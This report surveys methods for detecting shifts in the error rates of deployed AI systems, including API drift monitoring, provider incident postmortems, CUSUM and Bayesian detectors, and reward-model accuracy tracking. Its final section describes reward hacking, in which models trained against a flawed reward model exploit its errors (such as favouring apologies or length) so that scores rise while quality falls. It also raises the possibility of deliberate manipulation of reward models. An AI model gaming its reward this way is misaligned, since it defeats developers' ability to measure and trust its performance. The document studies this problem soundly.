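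Pan and colleagues write that the models used for cars would work for AI agents if operators recorded each failure, the system's configuration at the time, and how much the system was used. They know of no public collection of such records. Registries of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how much the systems were used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Companies may have suitable logs that they haven't published, since they often keep field data private.

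### Why a hazard within a task is not a hazard over months

The results on tasks and conversations cannot fill this gap, because they measure time from the start of each task or conversation. An agent with a constant hazard per human-minute might complete 80% of 20-minute tasks. If it attempts 100 of them a day, it fails about 20 times a day, this month and next. Its half-life of about an hour describes how far it gets through one task, not whether the daily count will change. The same is true if the hazard rises or falls within each task, since every new task starts from the first minute.

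The expected number of failures on day u is the sum, over that day's tasks, of

1 − Sᵤ(L),

where L is the length of a task and Sᵤ is the agent's within-task survival curve on that day. The count can shift because the curve changes or because the tasks do. If an update doubles the agent's hazard, it completes 0.8² = 64% of its 20-minute tasks and fails 36 times a day. If the agent stays the same but users start to give it 40-minute tasks, it also completes 64% and fails 36 times a day. A change-point model of the daily count would find the same jump in both cases. An operator can tell them apart only by recording the length of each task as well as its outcome.

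The laboratory studies could not have observed such a jump, because they tested fixed models under fixed conditions. They also censored conversations where the experiment ended, so a conversation that stays correct for eight rounds of pressure gives no information about round 30 or about the same assistant after its next update.

The two clocks are more closely linked for an agent that keeps its memory between tasks. An error stored during one task can cause failures in later tasks, so the hazard may depend on how long the agent has run since its memory was last cleared. To measure that, an operator would need to log each memory reset and follow the agent across tasks, which none of these studies did.

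## How often does the behaviour of deployed AI systems shift?

Sending a system the same input repeatedly can show whether the system itself has changed, regardless of what its users are asking. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints run by ten providers this way. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply.

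A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest ones with the reply. These log probabilities are so sensitive to changes in the model that, in laboratory tests, tracking them could detect a single step of extra training. But they also fluctuate between identical requests, partly because servers process each request in a batch with others, so the researchers needed a rule to distinguish lasting shifts from noise.

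The rule compares the latest 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them. For each token, it takes the absolute difference between the two average log probabilities, then averages these differences over all tokens. It flags a change if the result is above 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7, and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Observation time across the endpoints totalled 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes are independent, the 95% interval is 0.61 to 1.19.

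The true rate of change could well be higher. The thresholds exclude small shifts, and a drift over several weeks might never make two consecutive days differ enough to trigger the rule. But two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the count may include the same event twice. Providers confirmed none of the changes the researchers asked about. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

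### Differences between providers

The table shows seven of the ten providers. The intervals again assume that changes are independent.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
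| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Up to 30 |

OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but their underlying rate of change may still be above zero. If they change r times a year, the chance of seeing no change in that time is exp(−6.9r). This falls to 5% when r is 3.0/6.9 = 0.43, or about one change every two years and four months. At the overall average of 0.86 changes a year, the chance would be only 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints probably were more stable than most. DeepSeek's single endpoint also showed no changes, but it was observed so briefly that this is almost no evidence about its rate.

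The upper bound for OpenAI depends heavily on the assumption that its endpoints change independently. The 6.9 years of observation combine 19 endpoints, each followed for a little over four months. If OpenAI tends to change the software behind all its endpoints at once, the record is closer to one four-month observation than to 19 separate ones, and the upper bound rises to about 8 changes a year.

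Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies host these models, each with its own hardware and software. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of the same model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while the monitor flagged a change in DeepInfra's endpoint at nearly every check. A change-point model would describe DeepInfra's endpoint poorly, because no stable regime lasted long enough to estimate its failure rate. In December, the monitor flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

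A different detection method gave a higher rate. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for inputs on which a model is almost evenly split between two replies, so that a slight change in the model alters how often it gives each one. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days, a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year (95% interval 1.0 to 4.7). The sample was weighted towards cheap endpoints, which may change more often. One of the eight changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size.

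### Does the error rate change too?

These rates count changes in output, but an operator needs to know about changes in errors. On one Chutes endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Such a change might never produce a bad answer. Other changes can matter to one customer but not to another. The figure of 0.86 a year is therefore how often an operator has reason to check whether the failure rate has shifted. Nobody has measured what share of these output changes shift the failure rate.

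The few studies that track accuracy over time show several patterns. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting the band gaps of materials (an electrical property). One model's typical error shifted by nearly half a unit on November 20, 2024, when OpenAI changed the endpoint. A piecewise exponential model assumes sudden jumps like this one.

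Other records look more like noise. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, set to low reasoning effort, scored between 71% and 87% on four dates with identical settings. For *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on 16 models for two weeks in August 2026, most of them daily, and saw fluctuations but no consistent trend in any model. They argue that the fluctuations matter because they changed the models' ranking. But the top two models averaged 73% and 72%, and one answer is worth about one point on a test of this size, so chance alone would often make them swap places.

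Performance may also move in cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift, but they found daily and weekly rhythms with a total swing of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of ten answers varies by about 0.08 by chance, so the rhythm is hard to see in any one week. It also may not hold for other tasks. Chauvin and colleagues followed the same version of GPT-4o over the same months and flagged no changes, but their rule averages over whole days and would miss a daily cycle. If the rhythm is real, a retailer that moved its weekly check from Monday morning to Friday afternoon could find a change-point on the date of the move even if the model had not changed.

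The best-known evidence of drift, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2023 study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large changes in ChatGPT. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite its finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June of that year, and write that this happened without any version change. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions.

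### Two incidents with known dates

Change-point methods are easiest to judge when someone later establishes what changed and when. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done so twice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults. The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but the rollout to its own platforms and Google Cloud took until September 16.

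The second fault began on August 25 and occasionally put stray characters into answers, such as Thai script in an English reply. It affected Sonnet 4 until September 2 and two Opus models until August 28. The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as the start of the third fault, which made Haiku 3.5 sometimes drop the most probable next word until Anthropic reversed the change on September 4. Customers using different models therefore had different change-points in the same two weeks.

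The routing fault also made failures cluster. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. A model that assumes independent failures would understate the uncertainty in both the date of the change and the failure rate.

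Anthropic's tests missed the degradation, and at first its staff could not distinguish users' complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Anthropic reported on September 9 that the fault had begun five weeks earlier, on August 5, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

The second case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers March and April 2026. Again there were three causes, all in the products built around the model:

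| Period in 2026 | What was degrading the answers |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | A lower default setting for reasoning effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | The lower setting, and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning |
| April 7 to 9 | The bug alone |
| April 10 to 15 | None of the three |
| April 16 to 19 | An instruction to keep answers short |
| From April 20 | None of the three |

That makes six change-points in 47 days, counting the first and the last. The shortest periods between them lasted three and four days, so an operator with weekly totals could not pick them out. A prior that discourages closely spaced change-points would make these periods even harder to find.

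Tracking log probabilities would have missed all of this. The API, which other software uses to send requests to the model, was unaffected, so a monitor sending "x" to the API would have detected no change while Claude Code's users were getting worse results. Anthropic reports the size of the effect for only one of the three causes. The instruction to keep answers short lowered scores on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%.

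Calendar dates don't fully describe the deletion bug either, because it affected a session only after the user had left it idle for more than an hour, and then continued for the rest of that session. Measured from the start of a session, the failure rate would jump at a different time for each user. The April 16 instruction is easier to isolate. It arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6, so users who stayed on the older model got the instruction without the new model.

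Two versions of a model can also be in use under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* labels the models by month because the July versions stayed in use in two OpenAI products, Codex and Work, after the August versions came out in 2026. If a company used both versions but logged only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol", its record would mix two failure rates, and the average could move whenever staff switched between products that ran different versions.

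### Steps, ramps, overlaps and reversals

A jump to a new constant rate describes the start of most of these faults reasonably well. The routing fault is an exception, since it began with a small step and then grew over several days. Overlapping faults are harder to model, because the rate after each change-point combines the effects of all the faults active at the time. The rate dropped on April 7, 2026 when one fault ended, but another continued for three more days, so an operator could have mistaken the drop for a complete repair.

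Reversals are the most serious problem for projection. The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix, the stray characters in Sonnet 4 lasted eight days, and the Haiku fault lasted nine or ten. The three changes in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and four days. A ten-week forecast that held the degraded rate constant would have been wrong in all six cases.

The reversal of all six degradations overstates how often degradation ends quickly, because companies write postmortems about faults they have found and repaired, which leaves out declines that nobody noticed. Deliberate changes, such as replacing a Mistral model with a larger one, may never be reversed.

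### What would the model have projected on August 28, 2025?

Suppose a customer sends 10,000 requests a day to Sonnet 4 and, unrealistically, can see which ones go to the wrong server. By August 28 the routing fault has lasted 24 days and misrouted about 1,920 requests. A one-change model would correctly put the change at August 5 and the misrouted share at 0.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.76% to 0.84% if misrouted requests were independent. It would then project 80 misrouted requests a day indefinitely.

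The next day the share of misrouted requests began to rise, and in the worst hour it was 20 times the forecast. Anthropic has not published the average for the following days. If it was 8%, half the peak, and the fault ended for this customer on September 4, the customer would have had 4,800 misrouted requests in the six days from August 29 and none after that. The forecast for those six days was 480. The forecast total would have caught up with the actual total after 60 days, in late October, so the same forecast would have been far too low over one week and too high over three months.

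The narrow interval gives no warning of either error, because a constant tail makes no allowance for changes after August 28.

A real customer would have had much less evidence, because it sees bad answers but not which requests were misrouted. If 2% of answers are normally bad, but 12% are bad when the request is misrouted, the fault raises the overall failure rate from 2.00% to 2.08% on August 5, and to 3.6% in the worst hour. Even if the customer checked all 10,000 answers a day, the failure rates in the 24 days before August 5 and the 24 days after would differ by only about two standard errors, before any correction for searching over dates. The retailer's staff check 100 answers a week, among which they would expect 0.08 extra bad ones. Its model would almost certainly have found no convincing change by August 28 and projected the old rate.

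If the stray characters that began on August 25 caused more bad answers than the routing fault did, a model limited to one change would probably have dated that change to August 25, leaving four days of data for the projection.

### Can operators look up the dates?

Operators could avoid much of this estimation if providers announced every change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored 16 companies on what they disclose about changes to models after release. Nine of the companies serve their own models, and seven host other companies' models. Those serving their own models averaged 44% of the available points, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. One person did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence.

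All nine companies give their models versioned names, and eight publish release notes. The notes cover new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models, which only three or four of the companies document (the paper gives both numbers). Seven publish quantitative safety results. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the published evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested, but customers still have to trust the company that this version is the one in service.

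Some model names are meant to be reassigned to new versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, about one every two months. An operator who uses such a name can expect more frequent shifts than the 0.86 a year found by Chauvin and colleagues, although release notes give the dates of these releases. Five of the nine companies document names that stay fixed to one version. Using a fixed name avoids shifts caused by new versions, but the servers or software that run the model can still change.

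The host Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that today's version is identical to the one tested earlier. With the other providers, the version name in an operator's log is only the provider's statement of which version is running. Operators can check this independently by repeating tests on fixed inputs, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or contain clauses on competing products that could be read as restricting it.

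## How soon can a shift be detected while the system is running?

An analyst with a finished record can compare the weeks before and after every possible shift date. A live monitor has very little data from after the shift, and after each new observation it must either raise an alarm or wait. Waiting adds evidence but leaves a worse system running for longer.

False alarms also waste engineers' time. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that took an engineer about four working days to investigate. Two measures describe the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting shifts quickly. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay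 is the number of observations between a real shift and the alarm.

### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard live detector, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. It needs two rates, the normal failure rate θ₀ and the raised rate θ₁ that the operator wants to detect. Each graded answer adds a step z to a running total:

z = log(θ₁/θ₀) if the answer is bad, and z = log[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] if it is good.

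Hospitals use the same steps to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes. If the normal rate is 2% and the raised rate is 4%, a bad answer adds 0.693 and a good one subtracts 0.021. The total C never falls below zero:

C_new = max(0, C_old + z).

The detector raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. Resetting at zero prevents a long good period from building up a negative balance that would hide a later rise. The detector needs to store only one number, however long it runs.

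The table applies these steps to the retailer's ten-week record, with 100 graded answers a week and one update at the end of each week.

| Week | Bad answers | Change before any reset | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | +1.51 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 4 | +0.79 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 6 | +2.22 | 4.52 |
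| 10 | 5 | +1.51 | 6.03 |

A threshold of about 3.4 gives roughly one false alarm a year at this rate of grading, and the total passes it in week 9. A threshold of about 6.2 gives an average run length of 100,000 answers, or 19 years for the retailer, and the total has not reached it by week 10.

Both thresholds assume that failures are independent. Five bad answers in a row add 3.47 and can trigger the more sensitive alarm by themselves.

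The raised rate should be the smallest one worth detecting. With these steps, the total drifts upwards only if the true rate is above 2.9%, so a lasting rise to 2.8% could go unnoticed for a very long time. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) describes remedies such as running several CUSUMs side by side or estimating the raised rate as the data arrive.

### How many graded requests does it take?

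After the shift, the CUSUM rises by an average amount per graded request. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one observation gives for the new rate over the old:

D = θ₁ log(θ₁/θ₀) + (1 − θ₁) log[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)].

For a rise from 2% to 4%, D = 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079. Setting the threshold to the logarithm of the desired run length guarantees a run length at least that long, and dividing the threshold by D gives the approximate delay:

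delay ≈ log(average run length)/D.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, he showed in 1971 that no detector can do better than the CUSUM as the required run length grows towards infinity. For a run length of 100,000, the natural logarithm is 11.5, so the formula gives a delay of about 1,450 graded requests for a rise to 4%. A rise to 3% provides only 0.0022 nats of information per request, so detecting it takes about 5,200 requests.

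These figures are too pessimistic for an operator who wants a run length of exactly 100,000, because the guarantee is very loose when each observation carries so little information. A finer approximation from Wang and Xie gives an average run length of about 20 million in the first case at a threshold of 11.5. Lowering the threshold until the run length is 100,000 cuts the delay by more than half.

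| Rise in the error rate | Delay from the simple formula | Delay with a tuned threshold | Traffic needed if one request in 100 is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,450 graded requests | About 690 | 145,000 requests, or 69,000 if tuned |
| 2% to 3% | 5,200 graded requests | About 1,940 | 520,000 requests, or 194,000 if tuned |

A service that receives 10,000 requests a day and grades one in a hundred of them would need one to two weeks to detect a doubling of its error rate, and 19 to 52 days to detect a 50% increase. Some of the faults Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026 lasted only four to ten days, so such a monitor could easily have missed them.

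Grading twice as many answers a day halves the detection delay, but accepting more false alarms helps much less. In the simple formula, halving the run length between false alarms shortens the delay in detecting a rise to 4% by only 87 graded requests. The retailer, which can tolerate one false alarm a year, would detect that rise after about 335 graded answers on average, or a little over three weeks.

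Detection can be much faster with a richer signal than a yes-or-no grade. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses 33 measurements per token to detect when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates that each token supplies about 3.5 units of information, over 400 times as much as one graded answer in the 4% example. That estimate depends on a simple model of how the measurements vary, and it applies to the start of an error within one answer rather than a lasting rise in the error rate.

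Operators can check a detector's average run length and delay by running it on old logs, but some logs end before an alarm. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) treats these runs as right-censored and estimates both figures with the Kaplan–Meier method.

### What if the normal error rate is uncertain?

The CUSUM requires an estimate of the normal error rate, and a small error in that estimate can make false alarms much more frequent. If the operator assumes 2% but the true rate has always been 2.5%, the run length before a false alarm falls from 100,000 to roughly 10,000. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 graded answers, which the retailer would need 30 weeks to collect. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) studies how to monitor yes-or-no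 outcomes when the normal rate is not known.

Some systems have no stable period to use as a reference. In the conversations studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models began to decline at the first turn. Even with that decline removed, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini detected drift within 33 turns in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An operator who switches models will probably need to set the thresholds again.

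### Updating the probability of a change each week

Bayesian online change-point detection applies the averaging used on finished records to live data. It keeps a probability for every possible date of the latest change, including the possibility that there has been none. Each week it does three things:

1. It gives a fixed share of the total probability, say one-fiftieth, to a change at the start of this week.
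2. It multiplies the probability of each date by the chance of this week's count, given the counts since that date and averaged over the possible failure rates.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

With the Gamma(1,1) prior on the rates and a one-in-fifty chance of a change each week, the probability that the retailer's rate has changed at least once is 5% after week 6, 13% after week 9 and 18% after week 10. If the retailer expects a change every ten weeks, the probability after week 10 is about 60%. The CUSUM set for one false alarm a year raised an alarm in week 9. The results differ because the CUSUM threshold controls how often false alarms occur, whereas the Bayesian probability also depends on how common real changes are assumed to be.

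The method continuously estimates the current failure rate, so the operator can use the estimate directly in a projection. But an alarm that triggers at, say, a 50% probability of a shift has no guaranteed run length, so the operator would have to find it by simulation.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A test with a 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate only if the operator uses it once. Repeating it after every observation makes a false alarm much more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on simulated monitoring streams built from two sets of human-rated answers. An ordinary test on a rolling window, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one set and 67% from the other. A test designed for continuous checking did so on about 3%.

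These newer tests work like a gambler's bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the gambler starts with one unit of money, which doubles after each bad answer and is multiplied by 0.96/0.98 after each good one. If the error rate stays at 2%, the game is fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long play continues. The operator can therefore check the total after every answer and raise an alarm when it reaches 20 units.

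A gambler who starts long before the change will have lost almost everything by the time it comes. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a framework that avoids this. One version starts a new gambler with one unit at every answer and adds up all their holdings. After *n* answers the gamblers have staked *n* units in fair games, so the expected total is *n*. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 100,000, the average run length is at least 100,000.

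This guarantee holds as long as the chance of a bad answer, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 2%, so it doesn't require an exact normal rate. Clustered failures can break it, because one bad answer makes the next more likely and can push that chance above 2%.

The extra protection need not slow detection much. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves that such a detector can match the best possible delay for very long run lengths when scores stay within fixed limits. For yes-or-no grades with a normal rate of at most 2%, the paper's formula gives a delay of 1,450 requests, the same as before.

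Conformal test martingales use the betting idea without specifying a normal rate. They rank each new observation by how unusual it looks compared with the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that high ranks will come up too often. But after a change, the new observations join the comparison group and gradually look normal, so a slow detector may miss the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that weighted versions can allow for some expected change in the data.

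All these calculations assume the grades are correct, but operators often use another AI model to grade, and that model can change too. To detect this, Li has the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated, so any change in those scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one set of answers and 83% on the other. A conventional detector with carefully set thresholds detected it in 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

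### Can a monitor work without graded answers?

Grading is often the slowest and most expensive part of monitoring. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes monitoring with correct answers, which measures accuracy directly, from monitoring without them, which looks for changes in the model's outputs. Log-probability tracking is the second kind, so it can flag changes that cause no extra errors.

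Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to detect only harmful changes. Their method, D3M, applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It trains the last layer of the model to represent a range of plausible decision rules. For each batch of new inputs, it draws many rules from that range, measures how often each one disagrees with the model's usual answer, and records the highest rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is higher than in 90% of batches of familiar data.

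The table shows how often D3M detected shifts known to reduce accuracy.

| Data | Batches of 10 inputs | Batches of 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 74% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17) | 89% | 99% |

Fifty ungraded inputs are far fewer than the hundreds of graded ones that a CUSUM needs, but this comparison overstates D3M's advantage. These shifts replaced the whole source of the data, and D3M allows a 10% chance of a false alarm on every batch, so an operator who tested a new batch each day would get one about every ten days. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the heart data at 50 inputs.

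In hospital records where accuracy had barely changed over several years, D3M rarely raised an alarm, as intended. But no method of this kind can detect an error that changes neither the inputs nor the model's answers. If the retailer shortens its refund period and the assistant keeps quoting the old one, the same questions get the same confident answers, which are now wrong. The retailer needs at least some graded answers to discover the error.

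### How do the detectors compare on real records?

Besbes and colleagues tested 25 methods on 174 series of software speed measurements, in which Mozilla's engineers had marked the changes by hand. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of marked changes it found. An alarm counted as correct if it came within five data points of a marked change.

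| Method | Can it run live? | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods voting, at least three agreeing | No, it needs the later data | 78.4% |
| Mozilla's existing test | Partly, it waits for 12 later measurements | 70.6% |
| Bayesian online detection | Yes | 67.1% |
| Four live methods voting | Yes | 49.1% |
| Never raising an alarm | Yes | 40.7% |
| CUSUM | Yes | 31.3% |

A group of methods that analyse the finished series therefore got the best score. Among the live methods, only Bayesian online detection came close to Mozilla's existing test. The CUSUM scored lower than never raising an alarm. Never raising an alarm scores above zero because the scoring gives every method one correct point at the start of each series.

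The scoring probably explains much of the CUSUM's failure. An alarm six points after a real change counts as both a false alarm and a missed change, although a delay of that size may be unavoidable. The Bayesian method can avoid this penalty by assigning its detection to an earlier date. The engineers also disagreed about 22% of the changes, which one of them marked and no one else supported. The ranking may not carry over to AI error counts, which differ from speed measurements.

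### Fixed or moving baselines

Every detector compares new data with a baseline, which is hard to choose when the system learns. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that answered one another's questions and stored what they learned. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. A monitor whose limits were fixed during steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms afterward, although the agents were only learning normally. A monitor that reset its limits using the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms.

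A monitor with a moving baseline can, however, miss a slow enough change, accidental or deliberate, because the baseline shifts along with it. Suppose the retailer's error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over a year, and staff compare each month's 400 graded answers with the previous month's. The error rate rises by about 0.17 percentage points a month, but chance alone typically changes the difference between two months by a full point. Comparing each month with the first few months would eventually reveal the rise.

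Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. An operator can reduce the damage by using both a moving baseline to catch sudden jumps and a fixed baseline to check that the error rate stays below an acceptable level.

### Why the alarm is a bad place to start a projection

The alarm is raised when the evidence becomes strong enough, which is usually later than the change itself. A common estimate of the change-point is the last time the CUSUM was at zero before the alarm. For the retailer, that is the end of week 6, which is three weeks before the alarm and is also the date best supported by the full record.

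Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, shows that this estimate is biased. It is too early if the total is already above zero by chance when the rate changes, and too late if the total falls back to zero afterwards. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) instead constructs a set of plausible dates, using a method that works with any detector and relies on simulations of how that detector behaves. If the alarm was not premature, the set contains the true date with a probability the analyst chooses in advance.

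The failure rate estimated at the alarm also tends to be too high, because a chance cluster of bad answers makes an alarm more likely. With the retailer's threshold of 3.4, an alarm 100 answers after the last zero requires at least 8 bad answers, so the estimated rate is at least 8%. After 200 answers it is at least 5.5%, and after 400 at least 4.25%. If the true rate is 4%, every alarm within about 430 answers of the last zero gives an estimate that is too high, and the average delay is only about 335 answers.

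This error carries over into projections. At the week 9 alarm, the retailer has found 15 bad answers among the 300 graded since the last zero. At that 5% rate, it would project 50 failures over the next ten weeks, but if the true rate is 4%, it should project 40. A Bayesian estimate corrects the overestimate if its prior gives realistic weight to smaller rises, but a very spread-out prior leaves most of the error.

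The safest remedy is to use the old data to establish that something changed and new data to measure the rate. Answers graded after the alarm did not help trigger it, so their failure rate does not have this bias. The retailer has only one week of such answers, with 5 bad out of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. Grading 1,000 answers soon after the alarm would narrow the margin of error to about 1.2 percentage points if the true rate is 4%.

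## Can the method track the accuracy of a reward model?

A reward model replaces human graders with a learned score, which developers use to train language models or to choose among their answers. If the reward model starts giving high scores to bad answers, the system built on it can get worse while its scores improve. A change-point model can track this failure only if somebody keeps checking the reward model against judgements it did not produce.

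### From human comparisons to a score

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training procedure. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives the replies scores R₁ and R₂, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that a person prefers the first:

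P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of pairs of replies that it ranks the same way as an independent judge. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on the pairs used, and Ackermann and colleagues use pairs written by the current version of the model in training. In their toy example, accuracy fell quickly as that model diverged from the one that wrote the replies in the original comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that predicting the existing labels well is not enough for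 reward models in general, because training will lead to answers unlike the ones people labelled.

Each checked pair is one unit of exposure, and each disagreement with the independent judge is a failure. A reward model with 75% accuracy fails on 25 of every 100 pairs. These failures recur, like the retailer's bad answers, so the same likelihood applies.

### Why the score keeps rising

Choosing high-scoring answers also selects for the reward model's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score replies containing apologies highly. A language model trained on that score can raise it by apologising more, and the score alone doesn't show whether the replies have really improved.

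Random errors alone would only make the improvement smaller than it looks. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as training proceeds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests how this happens. If longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

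Their experiments measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. In best-of-n selection, a system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold model's rating of the chosen answers followed the curve

quality = d(a − bd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and those of the starting model, so it measures how far selection has moved the output. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly the gain shrinks. The table uses a = 1, b = 0.1 and, for simplicity, a reward model whose own score rises in a straight line.

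| d | Reward model's score | Quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. The score rises throughout, so an operator who saw only the score column would have no reason to stop.

These constants are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers, and the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They still advise caution in extrapolating, because models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately might not follow the same curve.

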